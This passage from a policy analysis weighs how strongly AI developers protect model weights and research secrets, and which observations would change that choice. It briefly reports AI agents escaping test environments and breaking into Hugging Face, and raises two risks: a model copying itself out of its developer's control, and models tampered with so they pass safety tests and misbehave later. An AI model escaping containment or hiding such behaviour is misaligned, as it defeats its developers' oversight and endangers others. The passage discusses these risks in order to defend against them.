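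The risk that a model copies itself out of its developer's control doesn't depend on the gap. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Parrack's account gives no evidence that they took their own weights, but the incident shows that a developer can't assume its models will stay where it puts them. SL5's barriers against spies would also hinder a model trying to leave.

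The risk of sabotage is another reason for strong security, even if the gap is small. The Cipher Brief warns that China could tamper with American models so that they pass safety tests and misbehave later. A rival two months behind has at least as much reason to do this as one 18 months behind, because a small delay to American developers could let it take the lead.

All this makes SL3 a sensible minimum whatever happens to the gap. RAND's SL3 controls address 31 of the most feasible attack methods, and a company can introduce them within a year. SL4 and SL5 are harder to justify on these grounds alone, since most criminals lack the resources of the attackers those levels are meant to stop. But a model that could break out of weaker protection would justify them even if China had already caught up.

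### What to protect first

Unreleased models that speed up AI research should be secured first. They are among the most valuable models to steal and the easiest to isolate, because they have no customers to serve. The developer's framework in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* follows similar reasoning. Its second security level applies to models that could help with cyber attacks or weapons of mass destruction, its third to models that significantly speed up AI research, and its fourth to models that automate it. The stated reason for the fourth level is that someone with enough computing power could use such models to quickly reach much more dangerous capabilities.

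Models with unusual hacking abilities also belong in the first group, even if a company offers them only to selected customers. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) studied Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of large American firms access to a frontier model and excluded Chinese and Russian firms. Relative to the excluded firms, those with access roughly doubled the number of hidden flaws they removed from their software. According to the study, finding a flaw is most useful when defenders do so before attackers.

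Commey's model gives a rough idea of how theft affects this head start. Suppose defenders need three months on average to put the model to use, which is a rate of 4 a year, and the developer doesn't release it publicly in the meantime:

chance that defenders finish first = 4 / (4 + attacker's yearly rate)

At Commey's baseline rate of 0.95 a year for well-resourced adversaries, the chance is 81 per cent. If weak security let them get the model in four months on average, the rate would rise to 3 a year and the chance would fall to 57 per cent.

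A company should protect some of its research secrets next. They may be worth more to China than any one model, but they are much harder to protect than weights. The company should therefore start with the secrets that would stay useful longest and that few people need to know, such as how it prepares its training data. It can also stop its coding assistants from passing one team's methods to another, since doing so would barely hinder research. Restrictions on researchers' travel and conversations can wait until the secrets are more valuable.

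Models already released to customers are the lowest priority for protection beyond SL3. A state gains less by stealing their weights because it can already use the models as a customer, and the isolation SL5 requires would prevent customers from using them. An older model needs even less extra protection once anyone can download an equally capable one, unless it was trained on secret data.

### Observations that should change the decision

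A company should decide in advance what evidence would make it tighten or relax its security, because it will need months to act. The thresholds below are judgements based on the examples.

| Observation | Response |
|---|---|
| AI makes a company's overall progress at least 1.5 times as fast | Move the models responsible into SL5 protection |
| Major Chinese releases slip to a year or more apart, or distillation largely stops | Give the widening case more weight and speed up preparation |
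| Several Chinese developers stay within two months of the leaders on private tests through two rounds of American releases | Give near-parity more weight and postpone applying SL5 rules, but keep SL3 |
| Beijing stops Chinese companies from publishing their best weights | Expect more attempts by smaller states and criminals |
| A state steals a frontier model, or outside testers manage to copy one | Raise the estimated chance of theft |
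| Security rules slow research by more than about 25 per cent | Apply them to fewer projects |
| The United States and China agree on limits that each can verify | Keep the protection and consider sharing evidence of how it works |

The speed of AI research is the most urgent of these to measure. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He can see unreleased models, but he was arguing for a slowdown and gave no measured speed-up. Public capability scores showed no clear acceleration by that month. The embedded evaluators he proposes could settle the question by comparing how long similar research projects take with and without the newest model. If they found an overall speed-up of 1.5 times, a company that hadn't started building SL5 facilities would be several years late.
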